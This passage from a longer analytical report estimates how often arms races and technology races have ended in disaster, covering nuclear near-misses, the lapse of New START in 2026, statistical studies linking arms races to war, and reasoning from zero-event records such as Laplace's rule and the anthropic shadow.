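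The lower limit is the weak point. If Cuba-like crises occur once every 66 years and a fraction $p$ of them end in nuclear war, they add an annual risk of $p/66$. Kennedy's odds give between 0.5 and 0.8 per cent, close to Hellman's figure. Bundy's give 0.015 per cent, and even fifteen such crises would bring only a 14 per cent chance of war. Hellman could reply that false alarms and smaller crises add to the total, and that Bundy made his estimate before anyone in Washington knew about the torpedoes. Still, the answer depends mostly on whether one believes Kennedy or Bundy, who were in the same room.

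A constant annual rate adds up over a lifetime. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in 80 years is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{80} \approx 0.55.$$

Hellman's range gives a probability of between 23 and 91 per cent. Simon Beard, who studies human extinction, compared four published estimates that ran from 0.001 to 7 per cent a year. As a compromise between them, he settled on about 0.1 per cent a year, possibly much more, which gives 8 per cent over 80 years. Assuming that a nuclear war has a 10 per cent chance of killing any given person, Beard puts the lifetime risk of dying in one at 1 in 125, about the same as the risk of dying in a car crash.

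The highest well-known estimate, from *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2013), is a 61 per cent chance of nuclear war over the 66 years after 1945. Lundgren used a Bayesian model with three routes to war. It starts from an initial guess and adjusts it to the evidence, including the fact that no such war happened.

| Route to nuclear war | Estimated chance | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis that leaders escalate | 13.4% | The starting guess averages Kennedy's and Bundy's odds, and all other crises together were as risky as Cuba |
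| An accident or false alarm | 44.1% | One mishap, Petrov's, counts as a real mistake |
| A conventional world war that turns nuclear | 19.2% | Without nuclear weapons, such a war would start in 2.5% of peaceful years, and 65% of them would turn nuclear |

The chance of escaping all three is 0.866 × 0.559 × 0.808, or 39 per cent.

These figures include events that could have happened but did not, such as a world war. Counting only the crises and mishaps that occurred, Lundgren estimates the risk at 44 per cent. That estimate depends heavily on the Petrov incident, which Lundgren treats as a case in which the Soviet command mistook a mishap for an attack, although Petrov reported a false alarm. Without the incident, the risk from mishaps drops from 35 to 15 per cent, and the combined risk drops from 44 to about 27 per cent. When Lundgren halved or doubled all ten of the model's main assumptions,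 choosing whichever change lowered the risk, the estimate of 61 per cent fell to 16 per cent. Changing them all in the other direction raised it to 95 per cent.

The 61 per cent estimate is for nuclear war, and the risk of a global catastrophe would be lower because a war could have stopped after a few weapons. Whether a large war would kill a tenth of humanity depends partly on how much smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests, which climate scientists still debate. The estimates are too uncertain to show whether the risk of war was nearer 10 or 60 per cent. But it is hard to argue that the risk was negligible, since that would require Bundy's odds or better in every crisis and almost perfect handling of every false alarm.

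### Luck or safeguards?

Lewis and colleagues examined 13 incidents and concluded that the world had been lucky. In their view, individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying orders or procedures, and nobody can count on that to continue. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that no incident since 1945 had come close to nuclear war.

One way to judge how much credit the safeguards deserve is to ask what would have happened if the person or device that stopped an incident had failed. In November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live screens at the American warning centre. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found nothing. Several independent checks remained, so the safeguards deserve most of the credit. At Goldsboro only one switch was left to prevent a nuclear explosion. Engineers had installed it for that purpose, but a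 system that gets down to its last barrier has not worked well. The United States has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, and none caused a nuclear explosion. This is some evidence of sound design, although in many of the early cases the bomb did not contain its nuclear core.

The Cuban missile crisis better supports the view that luck prevented catastrophe. Arkhipov's presence on B-59 made the rule for firing its nuclear torpedo stricter than on the other submarines, and chance determined which submarine the destroyers cornered hardest. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev controlled the lost U-2, and an invading force would not have known about the nuclear weapons it faced. Safeguards seem to have handled mistakes in calm periods, when leaders had no reason to expect an attack, but a severe crisis weakened several of them at once.

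The arms race made that combination more dangerous over time. As missiles became more accurate, each side feared losing its own before it could fire them, and planned to launch within about fifteen minutes of a warning of attack. In Lundgren's model, the risk of war through mishaps over 44 years is 18 per cent without launch-on-warning and 71 per cent with it. The inputs are guesses, but it is hard to dispute that launch-on-warning raises the risk. Both sides were most ready to launch quickly between the late 1970s and the end of the Cold War, and it seems to have been luck more than design that no crisis as bad as the Cuban missile crisis occurred in those years.

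### From the Baruch Plan to the end of New START

The first attempt at coordination came in June 1946, when the United States was still the only nuclear power. The American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs only once inspections were in place, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first. Each side was asking the other to accept a temporary disadvantage in a weapon that could decide a war. Belfield blames the plan's failure on both a lack of American interest and Stalin's distrust. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

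The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium in September 1961 and soon exploded the largest bomb ever tested, and the United States resumed its own tests. In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban crisis, the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. Each could check the others from abroad because wind carries radioactive traces of open-air tests across borders. France and China refused to join. France tested in the open until 1974 and China until 1980, but their tests made up well under a tenth of the total explosive power of all open-air tests. The treaty ended most of the fallout, but the arms race continued with underground tests.

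Other agreements limited the number of rivals and weapons. Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen or more countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. A 1968 treaty committed most countries to forgo them, and nine countries have them today. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, and agreed to deep cuts in 1991. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 now, partly because the Cold War ended. But limiting the number of weapons did little to prevent false alarms. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 all happened while the superpowers were broadly keeping to agreed ceilings.

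New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty that capped the two largest nuclear arsenals. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with inspections, according to Good Authority's *Good to know as New START expires, what's next*. The treaty weakened before it expired. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, as Dumbacher notes in *Nukes Without Limits*, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. An American compliance report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* judged that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number in 2024. If so, Russia stayed close to the limit even without inspections.

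Russia offered to respect New START's limits for another year, without verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no American reply. American officials argued that a treaty with Russia alone no longer made sense when China was also building up its forces. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START, told the Senate that Russia could "very rapidly" load stored warheads onto its missiles and that another year of limits would prevent this (Breaking Defense, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

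For the first time in more than half a century, no agreement caps the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, so the two countries are again in an uncoordinated race over numbers of weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that without shared information, each side will plan for the worst. American planners did that in 1957, when they had no way to count Soviet missiles. Satellites now make such a large mistake unlikely, but they can't show how many warheads a missile carries, which inspectors could check.

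Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their statement. China has long rejected three-way cuts, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of Russia and the United States. It did not repeat its usual demand that those two countries make deep cuts before it will negotiate, which may be a small opening for talks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

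## How often do arms races end in war?

Estimates of the risk of nuclear war are largely guesswork, because no two nuclear powers have fought one. There is more evidence about older arms races, since countries have armed against each other many times since 1816, when the main data sets begin. Political scientists have argued for decades about how often these races ended in war.

The obvious approach is to list the races and see how each one ended. *Arms Races* (Huntington, 1958) lists 13, starting with the naval race between France and England in 1840. It defines an arms race as a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions that have conflicting purposes or fear each other. According to the editor of a 1987 reprint, five of the races ended in war, three ended in arms-control agreements and four petered out. The remaining one, the nuclear race between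 the United States and the Soviet Union, was still running.

Five of the twelve completed races, or 42 per cent, ended in war, but that figure is fragile. Four of the five ended in the Second World War and the other in the First, so the sample contains only two separate wars. The editor also classified the naval race between Britain and Germany as having petered out in 1912, two years before those countries went to war. Counting that race as one that ended in war raises the share to half.

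Huntington thought that races to build more of the same weapons were more dangerous than races to build better ones, because they take up more and more of each country's resources. He thought a race over quality might even be "a most desirable form of competition" for the superpowers. This distinction matters for technology races, which are mostly about quality. Four of the six races that the editor classified as purely over numbers ended in war, compared with one of the six that involved new types of weapon. But three of those four were part of the run-up to the Second World War, so the difference may be due more to the circumstances of the 1930s than to the type of race.

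### Counting disputes instead of races

Most later studies count *militarised disputes*, episodes in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Researchers check whether both sides had been arming rapidly before each dispute, then compare how often disputes with and without this build-up became wars.

Counting disputes rather than races gives a larger sample, but the rate per dispute is not the chance that an arms race ends in war. Suppose that 26 per cent of disputes after an arms race become wars. If two racing countries have three such disputes, and the risks are independent, they have about a 60 per cent chance of going to war. If they never have a dispute, their race doesn't appear in the data.

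Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, studied 99 disputes between major powers and found that nearly all those that followed an arms race became wars. Diehl (1983), in a reply with the same title, found no clear link. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the argument by combining the rival measures and lists of disputes. The newest count uses Steven Miller's data set *mmb_war* (2025), which covers 2,324 confrontations between pairs of countries that regarded each other as rivals.

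The table gives each result. The relative risk is the rate of war after an arms race divided by the rate without one.

| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one | Relative risk | Share of wars with no arms race before them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19.4 | 12% |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) | 1.9 | 77% |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 | 55% |
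| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 2.6 | 90% |

A later reproduction of Diehl's table gives 3 wars in 13 disputes that followed an arms race and 9 wars in 73 other disputes. These figures don't match Diehl's abstract, which reports that 25 per cent of disputes after an arms race ended in war and that almost 77 per cent of the wars had no arms race before them. Swapping the 9 with the 10 disputes that followed an arms race but didn't end in war gives 3 wars in 12 disputes and 10 in 74, which fit both percentages. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

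### Why Wallace's figure fell

Wallace fitted a smooth curve to each country's military spending and multiplied the two countries' growth rates before the dispute. The product was meant to be high only if both were arming fast, but it can also be high when one country does nearly all the arming. For example, growth rates of 30 and 2 per cent give 60, while 7 and 8 per cent give 56. Wallace never published the index values, and Diehl could not reproduce them.

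The other problem was how Wallace counted the world wars. He split each dispute among several countries into pairs, so a war between three powers on one side and two on the other became six wars. Most of the evidence for the 82 per cent figure came from these pairs. One of them was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the Soviet Union joined a war already under way. Statistical tests treat every case as separate evidence, but France and Russia did not decide independently to fight Germany in 1914.

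Diehl counted each of these disputes once and required spending on both sides to grow faster than a set threshold. Michael Horn used a similar method with different thresholds. Morrow (1989) reports in *A Twist of Truth* that, in Horn's version, at most 9 of 15 six-year arms races and 6 of 13 twelve-year ones ended in war. The same list of disputes gave rates of 25, 46, 60 and 82 per cent, depending on how researchers defined an arms race and treated the world wars.

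Diehl's result is weaker evidence against a link than it might seem. With only three wars after an arms race, the data are compatible with anything from a 40 per cent lower risk to an almost sixfold higher one. That range includes Sample's estimate:

$$\frac{14/53}{17/204} = \frac{0.264}{0.083} \approx 3.2.$$

The margin of error on Sample's figure runs from about 1.7 to 6, if the disputes are independent. Sample found a significant link between arms races and war with every measure and every list of disputes, and removing the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. Many of the disputes that Wallace and Diehl both counted as arms races without a war were between countries that fought each other within five years. But a longer window catches more wars after any dispute, so it strengthens the link only if it raises the war rate more for disputes with arms races than for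 those without.

Miller's figure is close to Sample's, but it also counts pairs of countries, so its 200 "wars" include many pairs from the same conflicts. Miller rebuilt a list of arms races from an earlier study and left out some that the spending data did not support. For example, the earlier list included Ethiopia and Somalia in the 1970s, but Miller found only one year of Somali mobilisation, in 1974. The two countries went to war in 1977, so a judgement like this can change whether a war counts as having followed an arms race.

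Better data might also change all of these figures. In *Measuring Arms*, Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025) warn that gaps and errors in military spending records threaten the validity of existing findings. Even perfect records would be a rough guide to a technology race, because a country can also increase its military spending by recruiting more soldiers or paying them better.

### Most wars start without an arms race

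In Sample's data, only 14 of the 31 wars followed an arms race. The share is lower in samples that include weaker countries. Richard Stoll, a political scientist, noted in a 2017 review that only 13 of 79 wars between states from 1816 to 1992 followed an arms race. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician who pioneered the statistical study of war, found that historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, although he suspected that they had missed some.

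Major powers seem to enter arms races more often than other countries. An arms race came before about a fifth of the disputes in Sample's data, all of which involved major powers, but only 4 per cent of the confrontations in Miller's data.

These shares limit how much war can be attributed to arms races. In Sample's data, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race became wars. At the lower rate for other disputes, four or five would have. If arms races caused the whole difference, they account for nearly 10 of the 31 wars. The same calculation for Miller's data gives 12 of 200. Both calculations leave out wars that grew from disputes that an arms race itself started.

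### Does arming cause war, or does hostility cause both?

Countries seldom race against their friends. Richardson's model of an arms race, from the first half of the twentieth century, makes the difficulty clear. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two countries' levels of arms:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h.$$

The terms $k$ and $l$ measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons, $a$ and $b$ measure how much the cost of its own weapons restrains it, and $g$ and $h$ represent grievances unrelated to weapons. The race settles at a stable level if $ab$ is greater than $kl$, and otherwise it speeds up without limit. If the two countries are identical, with $a = 1$, $g = 1$ and $k = 0.5$, each settles at 2 units of arms. With $k = 0.9$, each settles at 10, and doubling the grievance doubles the level of arms in either case. A grievance can also start a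 war directly, in which case the arms race would come before the war without causing it.

Hostility alone could produce Sample's numbers. Suppose that arming makes no difference, but that bitter enemies go to war in 32 per cent of their disputes and other countries in 4 per cent. If bitter enemies account for 80 per cent of the disputes after an arms race and 15 per cent of the others, then 26 per cent of disputes become wars after an arms race and 8 per cent without one, as Sample found. To explain the whole difference, bitter hostility would have to be at least three times as common in disputes that follow an arms race and at least triple the risk of war, and neither condition seems implausible.

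In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample that researchers should stop repeating two-way comparisons and find out whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) addressed part of this question in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*. They studied only strategic rivals, from 1816 to 1993, so they did not compare enemies with countries that had no quarrel. They identified arms races without looking at whether a dispute followed.

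Researchers need to identify arms races independently of disputes, because an arms race that deters a dispute won't appear in a list of disputes. Suppose that 100 pairs of rivals arm and have 10 disputes, of which 3 become wars, while 100 other pairs don't arm and have 40 disputes, of which 4 become wars. The rate of war per dispute is 30 per cent for the armed pairs and 10 per cent for the others, even though arming has prevented a war. Gibler and colleagues found no sign of such deterrence. Arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, and the link remained when they modelled the start of a dispute and its growth into a war as separate steps.

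This is the best evidence that arms races are more than a side effect of having an enemy. But hostility between two rivals rises and falls, and governments often arm because they expect to fight soon. In a 2011 study, Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl found a higher chance of war only when an arms race came late in a long rivalry, after many disputes. If weapons were dangerous regardless of who held them, early arms races should have raised the risk too. But a 2012 study by Sample found that joint build-ups made disputes more likely to become wars among both rivals and non-rivals.

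An arms race could also plausibly cause a war itself. Morrow argues that when military superiority swings back and forth, the country temporarily ahead is tempted to attack before its rival catches up. This would help explain why only some arms races end in war, since neither country has this temptation if neither gains a clear lead. Germany began rearming before Britain and France did in the 1930s, and some historians think Hitler chose to fight in 1939 partly because Britain and France were catching up. On this account, the race affected when Germany acted on its hostility, so a slower race might have delayed the war without preventing it.

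The statistics therefore suggest that arms races add a real but modest risk of war. Disputes that follow an arms race become wars two to three times as often as other disputes, but some of that difference, perhaps most, would exist even without the arms race.

### Can arming keep the peace?

Governments that arm usually say they are trying to prevent a war. A country that can defeat an attacker, or at least inflict heavy losses, gives its enemies a reason not to attack. Glaser argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004) that arming can be a state's best choice even if it might provoke a war, because being weak could be more dangerous. An arms race reduces a country's security when the build-up poorly suits the threats the country faces. An average over all arms races could therefore hide some that prevented a war and others that started one.

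The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito took the deterrence argument further with a model in which a nuclear arms race could make war less likely by leaving each side able to retaliate after any attack. *Arms Races and War Initiation* (1986) found that this result depended on questionable assumptions, and that arms races were unlikely to produce a stable peace in most of the alternative models it tested. Near-complete disarmament could also be dangerous, presumably because a few hidden weapons would then be decisive, but cutting arsenals to moderate levels did not raise the chance of war. Some studies find a weaker link between arms races and war after 1945. Nuclear deterrence may be one reason, and luck may be another, since the Cuban missile crisis came close to war.

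*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) is the most recent test of deterrence and uses data on 161 countries over 75 years. It found that higher military spending did not make conflict more likely over the next two or three years. A 12 per cent increase in spending went with a 2 per cent lower chance of conflict ten years later. Countries in the data were in conflict about 26 per cent of the time, so this is a fall to roughly 25.5 per cent.

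That decline came from civil wars, and spending had no detectable effect on wars between states in the main analysis. In a separate analysis of pairs of countries, an 11 per cent rise in combined spending was associated with a 5.3 per cent lower chance of conflict ten years later. But this result appeared only when Benmelech and Monteiro included indirect conflicts, such as one country backing the other's enemies, and it was based on only 61 conflicts. Combined spending can also rise when only one country arms, so this is not a direct test of arms races.

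Benmelech and Monteiro argue that they have probably understated the benefit, because countries spend more when they expect a war. That is reasonable, but there could also be a bias in the other direction, since a country that is growing richer can afford a larger army and may also become less prone to civil war for other reasons. The effect also differed by type of government. The same 12 per cent increase went with a 3.6 per cent lower long-run chance of conflict in democracies and a 0.84 per cent higher chance in autocracies, which may be more likely to arm for an attack.

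Heavier spending also made the wars that happened deadlier. A 12 per cent increase in spending was associated with 1.8 per cent more battle deaths a year, although the country that spent more lost fewer of its people. If both estimates are right, the extra deaths almost cancel the 2 per cent fall in the chance of conflict.

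## How often have uncoordinated races ended in disaster?

Political scientists can count arms races and wars using lists of hundreds of disputes, but a count of technology races has to start from just six cases. The table lists the extent of the harm from each race and a grade for the evidence that racing caused it.

| Technology | Local disaster | Mass harm | Global catastrophe | Evidence that racing caused the harm |
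|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | Yes | Yes | No | Fair for about 40 explosions, weak for the rest |
| Radio | No | No | No | No disaster to explain |
| Aviation | Yes | Yes | No | Fair for a few crashes, weak for the total |
| Automobiles | Yes | Yes | No | Fair for the extra driving, weak for the danger per mile |
| Medicines | Yes | Yes | No | Weak |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | No, but several near misses | Strong for test fallout, fair for the bombings of 1945 |

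Some entries depend on what they include. Motor vehicles reach the lowest level mainly because of bus crashes. Aviation here covers only carrying people and mail. If it included bombing, the firebombing of Tokyo alone would put it at ten times the threshold for mass harm, and rivalry between states would be an obvious cause.

Five of the six technologies caused both local disasters and mass harm, so the strong claim, that races usually end in disaster, looks right at both levels. It looks a little weaker if we count only harm from before effective rules, because airliner crashes reached 10,000 deaths after governments had begun to regulate flying. That leaves four cases of mass harm out of six.

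The numbers drop much further when the count includes only harm that would not have happened without the race. Racing probably caused local disasters in three cases. Some steamboat captains blew up their boilers trying to beat another boat, Boeing kept quiet about the 737 MAX's new software partly because it was competing with Airbus, and the United States built the atomic bomb because it feared Germany would build one.

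Of the six cases, probably only nuclear weapons pass the same test for mass harm. Races between steamboats killed at most about 1,300 people, and thalidomide's maker was defending a patented best-seller, not chasing a rival. Cars are harder to classify. Competition made them cheap, so people drove more, and if the extra driving caused even 1 per cent of America's four million road deaths, it killed 40,000 people. Few people who warn about races have this kind of harm in mind, but counting it raises the total from one case in six to two.

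These outcomes can also be compared with what would have happened under coordination, rather than without a race. A ban on leaded petrol in 1925 and an earlier ban on open-air nuclear tests would each have prevented mass harm. Drug laws like the American one would probably have spared most of thalidomide's victims, which perhaps makes it a third case. The lack of rules therefore explains at least as much of the record as rivalry does.

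### Five more cases

Another choice of technologies might have given another answer. Five more provide a quick check.

- **The space race.** In October 1960 a Soviet rocket exploded on its launch pad and killed dozens of people. The marshal in charge had pressed engineers to keep working on it while it was full of fuel. It was a ballistic missile, so this is a local disaster of the space race only if missiles and space rockets count as one technology.
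- **Gas warfare, 1915–1918.** Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, despite an earlier treaty against gas shells, and both sides went on to deadlier gases. Gas killed roughly 90,000 people and injured about a million. Some of the dead would otherwise have died from shells or bullets, but this is still the clearest case of mass harm from a race apart from nuclear weapons.
- **The Soviet biological weapons programme.** The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk was a local disaster, and the programme behind it grew partly from a mistaken belief about the United States.
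- **CFCs.** Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded petrol, developed these refrigerants in 1928 to replace poisonous ones. Until 1974 nobody realised that they could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Skin cancer kills more than 100,000 people a year, so a rise of just 1 per cent for a decade would amount to mass harm. Ignorance explains it much better than rivalry.
- **Electricity.** Thomas Edison and George Westinghouse fought in the late 1880s over which kind of current to supply. Electrocution now kills more than 10,000 people a year in India alone, but that reflects how many people use electricity, not a quarrel in which Edison's main argument was that his rival's current was dangerous.

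The next table adds these cases to the first six. It leaves out harm that racing caused only by increasing use of the technology, such as the deaths from extra driving.

| | Six cases | Eleven cases |
|---|---|---|
| Local disaster from any cause | 5 (83%) | 9 (82%) |
| Mass harm from any cause | 5 (83%) | 8 (73%) |
| Global catastrophe | 0 | 0 |
| Local disaster probably due to racing | 3 (50%) | 6 (55%) |
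| Mass harm probably due to racing | 1 (17%) | 2 (18%) |

The share of races that ended in disaster is similar in both counts, at one in six and two in eleven, but this is weak evidence because both samples are so small. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from under 1 to 64 per cent for the first count and from 2 to 52 per cent for the second.

Racing probably caused mass harm in two of the three weapons races and in none of the eight civilian ones, so a sample of only weapons or only civilian technologies would give a base rate very different from the overall average.

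Both lists probably exaggerate how often races go wrong, because historians pay more attention to the deadly ones. If there have been 50 technology races, and the eleven include every one that led to mass harm, the share with mass harm from any cause would be 16 per cent instead of 73, and the share with mass harm due to racing would be 4 per cent. Nobody knows the real number of races, which depends on what counts as a separate race.

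### How much a count of zero can show

None of the eleven races caused a global catastrophe, but it does not follow that the risk is zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. Let $p$ be the unknown chance that a race ends in global catastrophe, and suppose that at the start every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The chance of seeing $n$ races without a catastrophe is $(1-p)^n$, so a clean record makes the low values of $p$ more plausible. The chance that the next race ends in catastrophe is the average of $p$ after that adjustment:

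$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

With six cases, the rule gives 1 in 8. It adds two imaginary races to the ones observed, one that ended in catastrophe and one that didn't.

The other common method asks how high $p$ could be without making the clean record too surprising. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive the answer for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would occur only one time in twenty:

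$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

With no global catastrophe in six races, the upper bound on the rate of catastrophe is 39 per cent. If four races in ten ended in catastrophe, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing six in a row without one. Carter and Woolson caution against calling a treatment harmless on so little evidence.

| Races without a global catastrophe | Laplace's rule | Haldane's rule | 95% upper bound |
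|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 11% | 95% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% | 78% |
| 6 | 12.5% | 1.6% | 39% |
| 11 | 8% | 0.6% | 24% |
| 50 | 2% | 0.04% | 6% |

The third column comes from the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane. Laplace's rule assumes from the start that a catastrophe will happen sooner or later if the races go on long enough. As Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, explain, Haldane suggested in 1932 that one should take seriously the possibility that the event never happens. If that possibility starts with a probability of one half, six clean cases raise it to seven-eighths, and the chance of a catastrophe in the next race is

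$$\frac{1}{8} \times \frac{1}{8} = \frac{1}{64}.$$

The first factor is the probability, given the six cases, that catastrophes are possible at all, and the second is Laplace's estimate of the risk if they are. The same cases therefore give a risk of 12.5 per cent if one assumed beforehand that catastrophes were possible, or 1.6 per cent if one allowed that they might not be.

The starting assumption in Laplace's rule is hard to defend here because it gives the first race a 50% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, which is implausible for a technology like steamboats. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) warn in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* that the rule gives probabilities that are too high when there is little data and good reason to expect a long wait before the event.

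### Are the cases alike and independent?

Laplace's rule and the upper bound both treat races as repeated draws from the same urn. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, uses that image for technology in general. Inventors keep pulling out balls, most of them white or grey, and a black one would destroy the civilisation that drew it. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies that the urn is a very crude model, because engineers develop each technology step by step from earlier ones. In principle, people can look into the urn and see where the dangerous inventions are.

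That objection applies fully to the count. Among the first six technologies, only nuclear weapons could have killed a tenth of humanity, at least within a short time, so the sample shrinks to one. The upper bound is then 95 per cent, which rules out almost nothing. Adding the Soviet biological weapons programme makes two cases and lowers the bound to 78 per cent. A list of fifty races would lower it to 6 per cent, but the list would have to include things like typewriters and sewing machines, whose safety is no evidence about the safety of a bomb.

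The cases aren't independent either. The same two governments ran the nuclear arms race and the space race over the same years. A nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 would have ended both, so the absence of disaster in the two races is closer to one piece of evidence than two.

It is also unclear what counts as one trial. Sevilla and Erdil imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If the decade is one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 33 per cent chance of an earthquake in the next decade. If each year is a trial, the same quiet decade gives 48 per cent. They suggest a formula that avoids the problem, in which the chance of at least one event in the next $t$ years, after $T$ years without any, is

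$$1 - \frac{1}{1 + t/T} = \frac{t}{T+t}.$$

The world has gone 81 years since 1945 without a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity. The formula gives a 1.2 per cent chance of one in the next year and about 50 per cent in the next 80. These figures are a poor forecast because they don't account for crises, false alarms or treaties, and they share the upward bias of Laplace's rule. But they do show that 81 years without such a war are, by themselves, only weak evidence that one is unlikely.

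Medical researchers face a related difficulty with patients who are still in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of no side effects to ask how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. People have had two centuries to observe the harm boilers can do, but the nuclear race is still going on and its worst outcome may not have happened yet.

### Nobody records an extinction

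No civilisation seems to have destroyed itself with its own inventions, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wisdom. Ćirković objects that luck is "notoriously difficult" to prove. A more specific reason to distrust this record is that historians could never find an extinction in it, since a race that killed everybody would leave nobody to count it.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, turned this into a calculation. Let $P$ be the chance that a catastrophe happens in some period and $Q$ the chance that humanity survives it. Among the histories that still contain people at the end, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

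$$\frac{PQ}{1 - P + PQ}.$$

If $P$ is 50 per cent and $Q$ is 10 per cent, the share is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. The catastrophe was therefore 5.5 times as likely as it would seem from survivors' histories. For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on the past. They wrote mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions, which leave a long geological record.

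Survivorship bias almost vanishes for a global catastrophe defined as the death of a tenth of humanity, because such an event could leave more than seven billion survivors. If survival is certain, $Q$ equals 1 and the formula gives $P$ exactly. Even with $Q$ at 90 per cent and $P$ at 50 per cent, the survivors' histories understate the risk by only about 5 per cent. Survivorship therefore does not explain the zero in the table of counts, although it might explain a zero for human extinction.

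*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that humanity's long survival is evidence that the risk of extinction is low, and that this evidence exactly offsets the bias Ćirković and colleagues describe. Thomas compares two ways of studying a diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on the diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack learns nothing, because the selection guaranteed that result. If the researcher instead picked ten people at random when they were young, and all of them reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Thomas thinks humanity's situation resembles the second study. An observer who had watched the Earth from the safety of Mars would estimate the same risk as people on Earth, since both would have the same evidence.

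*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier forum essay, illustrates the point with two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger, survives, and must play again with either gun. A player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 0.1 per cent for one who plans to switch. If survival carried no information, switching would be as good as keeping the same gun.

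*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies the same reasoning to the Cold War. Suppose that, before taking our survival into account, the Cold War was equally likely to have carried a 99 per cent or a 10 per cent risk of extinction. People survive in 1 per cent of worlds with the higher risk and 90 per cent of worlds with the lower risk, so our survival makes the lower risk 90 times as likely as the higher one. According to the essay, the two main theories of how to reason from one's own existence agree on this result.

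The objectors seem to be right about the ordinary case. *Against Anthropic Shadow* could rescue the original argument only by assuming a great many inhabited planets and comparing us solely with beings at the same point in their planet's history, which is a very particular choice. But the record is still short. Surviving the Cold War is strong evidence against a 99 per cent risk of extinction but hardly any evidence against a 10 per cent risk, because most worlds with a 10 per cent risk also survive.

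A more ordinary survivorship bias may matter more, since the survivors of a conflict write most of its history. Bostrom mentions peoples destroyed by inventions made elsewhere, including many in the Americas after Europeans learned to cross the ocean. Portugal and Spain had competed hard over those voyages. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 55 million people, roughly a tenth of humanity, had died in the Americas by 1600. Disease caused most of the deaths, over a century, so calling this a single event or blaming it on ships is a stretch. But counting ocean navigation as a twelfth race would change the record from no global catastrophes in eleven races to one in twelve, and would raise the chance of catastrophe in the next race, by Laplace's rule, from 8 to 14 per cent.

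## What separated the benign races from the tragic ones?

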